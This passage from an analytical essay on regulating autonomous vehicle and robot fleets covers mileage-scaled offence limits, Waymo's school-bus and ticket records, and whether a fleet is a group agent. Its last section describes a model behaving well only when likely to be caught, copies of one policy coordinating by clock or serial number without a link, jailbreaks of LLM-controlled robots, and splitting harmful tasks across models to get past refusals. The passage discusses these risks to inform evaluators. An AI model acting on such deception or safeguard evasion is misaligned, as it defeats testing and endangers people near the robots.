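A company can be accountable for the whole service while evaluators test its parts. This answers another worry, that a boundary as wide as "the whole fleet and everyone who supports it" gives a tester nothing definite to do. Koopman himself suggests federal tests of how a car behaves around school buses, red lights and railway crossings, and a tester could begin all of these with one car on a track.

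A single record could also obscure who made a mistake. In January, the Austin car passed the bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No". Under California's system, the notice would go to the manufacturer whether the fault lay with the agent, the screen, the camera or the software. This is fair to the agent, who might otherwise take the blame for a badly designed job. But an investigator needs to know where the fault lay to prevent a repeat. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, offers rules for when responsibility passes between a computer driver and a human one. The rules don't fit this case easily, because the agent answered a question and never took over the driving.

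### Why a large fleet collects more offences

Points systems for people usually count offences without asking how far the person drove. This is tolerable because even a long-distance lorry driver covers perhaps 100,000 miles a year. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving 100 miles a day, covers 146 million miles a year, the same as 1,460 such drivers. A limit designed for one person would ban almost any large fleet, however well it drove.

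*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a report that Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. The table uses those fleet sizes, a small competitor and invented rates of serious traffic offences.

| Fleet | Miles a year | Offences per million miles | Expected offences a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cars | 1.46 million | 10 | About 15 |
| 4,000 cars | 146 million | 1 | 146 |
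| 20,000 cars | 730 million | 0.5 | 365 |

If the limit were 20 offences a year, the worst drivers would probably keep their permits and the best would lose theirs. A limit of two offences per million miles would reverse this. A 40-car fleet that just met that limit would average about three offences a year. Its chance of committing 15 or more would be less than one in a million, so a count that high would give the regulator enough evidence to act.

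Waymo makes the same argument about crashes, and asks people to judge it by its crash rate because its total number of crashes will rise as it drives more. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But the human crash figures it compares itself with exclude freeways, so its record is a weak argument against a freeway ban.

Fleet growth explains only part of the rise in Waymo's San Francisco parking tickets. Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024* reports that the company got 589 tickets that year, when it had about 300 cars in the city. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026, when the company had more than 1,200 cars in the wider Bay Area. The annual rate rose from about two tickets per car to about six. The cars may be parking worse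 or making more trips each, or wardens may be stricter.

The choice of rate matters too. For the Austin buses, Koopman compares 24 violations by 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with roughly 1% of human drivers. School Transportation News reports a much wider gap, one in four Waymo cars against one in 263 ordinary vehicles. Both comparisons are per vehicle, and a robotaxi drives far more than a family car.

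Waymo's cars covered about 7.5 million miles in Austin in the second half of 2025, based on totals that EVMagz reported for June and Waymo published for December. That gives about 3.2 violations per million miles. If an ordinary car drives 30 miles a day, it covers about 5,500 miles in six months, so Koopman's 1% becomes 1.8 violations per million miles and the other figure becomes 0.7. On this rough calculation, Waymo's cars passed stopped buses about two to five times as often per mile as human drivers, rather than 12 or 65 times.

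This may make Waymo's record look better than it is, because robotaxis also drive late at night and at other times when no school buses are out. The fairest measure would be violations per bus encountered, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

Rates also leave out the total amount of harm. In the table, the 20,000-car fleet has the best rate but still commits 365 serious offences a year. Koopman and Widen argue that a good average isn't enough, and that a company must also avoid negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Experts interviewed by Streetsblog NYC (2026) worry that robotaxis will draw people away from public transport, which would add car journeys. A regulator could use the rate to judge how well the fleet drives and the total to decide how large it should become.

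### Is a fleet a group agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group counts as an agent in its own right only if it has something like beliefs about its surroundings, something like aims, and the ability to act on both. The group must also keep its beliefs and aims reasonably consistent. A committee can do this if it has a procedure for settling disagreements among its members.

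Fifty robots with copies of one policy and no communication link between them don't meet these conditions as a group. One robot's map may show a corridor as blocked while another's shows it as open, and the fleet has no procedure for settling which is right. The robots may all have the same aim, but that doesn't make them a group agent.

A warehouse under central control comes much closer. Its controller keeps one record of the floor, works towards one set of deliveries and commands every robot. But the robots take measurements and move with little judgement of their own, so the warehouse looks more like one agent with many limbs than a group of agents.

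List and Pettit add that to be responsible as well, a group must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand the options and the evidence, and control what it chooses. Waymo as a company meets these conditions far better than its cars do. Its managers could study the school-bus violations and hear the school district's request to stop operating during bus hours, which they refused. When staff mark an area as blacked out, the company forms a view of that area and acts on it through every car there. Treating the fleet as one driver is therefore best understood as a way of adding up the company's conduct.

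Recent work on language models addresses the related question of how many agents exist when one model runs as many copies. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers distinguishes the model from the hardware and from the particular conversation. He favours the view that a user talks to something close to the running conversation. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after an aspen grove in Utah whose thousands of trunks share one root system. Kulveit warns that ideas about individual humans apply poorly to AI systems, because several things that coincide in a person can be separate in a model.

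Neither work is about robot fleets, but the distinctions apply to the 96 phone-packing robots. Counting by learned parameters gives one policy, at least between updates. Counting the servers that ran it gives up to six, and counting simultaneous attempts to pack a phone gives up to 96. Each count is useful for a different fault. A bad update affects the single policy, a crashed server affects the robots it was serving, and a dropped phone belongs to one attempt.

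### When the concern is harmful goals or misuse

Most of the tests discussed so far measure reliability, or how often a machine fails at its assigned task. An evaluator might also ask whether the model would pursue a harmful goal, or what a malicious person could do with it. Nothing published about Wuhan, San Francisco or Austin suggests that a harmful goal was involved.

A long clean record is much weaker evidence about harmful goals. If a model behaved well whenever it was likely to be caught, a million clean miles would show only that it hadn't yet detected a chance to misbehave without being caught. A points system would have the same weakness, because it relies on small offences coming before a large one. An attacker who took over the fleet's update server would also inherit the company's clean record.

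The absence of a live link gives limited protection, because copies of one policy could all act at noon on a chosen date using only their own clocks. They could also divide up the work by serial number, as the two robots at the narrow door did. An evaluator could in principle discover such coordination by testing a single copy, but only if they found the condition that triggers it.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used specially written prompts to make robots controlled by language models accept harmful tasks. The attack worked on all three systems they tried, including a commercial robot dog. A prompt like this affects the robot that receives it, while a change to the shared parameters could affect every robot. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether an intruder could reach a robot's prompts, the shared parameters, or both.

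Several robots may also be able to do together what none can do alone. Suppose a building has six exits and each robot can block one with a loaded cart. A test with one robot always leaves five exits open. If a harm requires k robots at once, tests with fewer than k will never produce it, however many times the evaluator runs them.

The robots' own safeguards could miss this too, because an instruction to leave a cart beside door 3 looks harmless to a robot that checks only its own orders. Somebody would have to see all six orders together to notice the danger. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated a similar weakness in software in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). By splitting a harmful task between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that didn't, they got results that neither model could reliably produce alone.

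No comparable evidence exists for commercial robot fleets. None of the operators discussed here appears to have published a test of whether its robots could cause serious harm by acting together, so the size of the danger is unknown. Current robots are often slow, and on-board limits on speed and force still restrain each one if the central model sends a bad command, but a robot can block a door without exceeding either limit.
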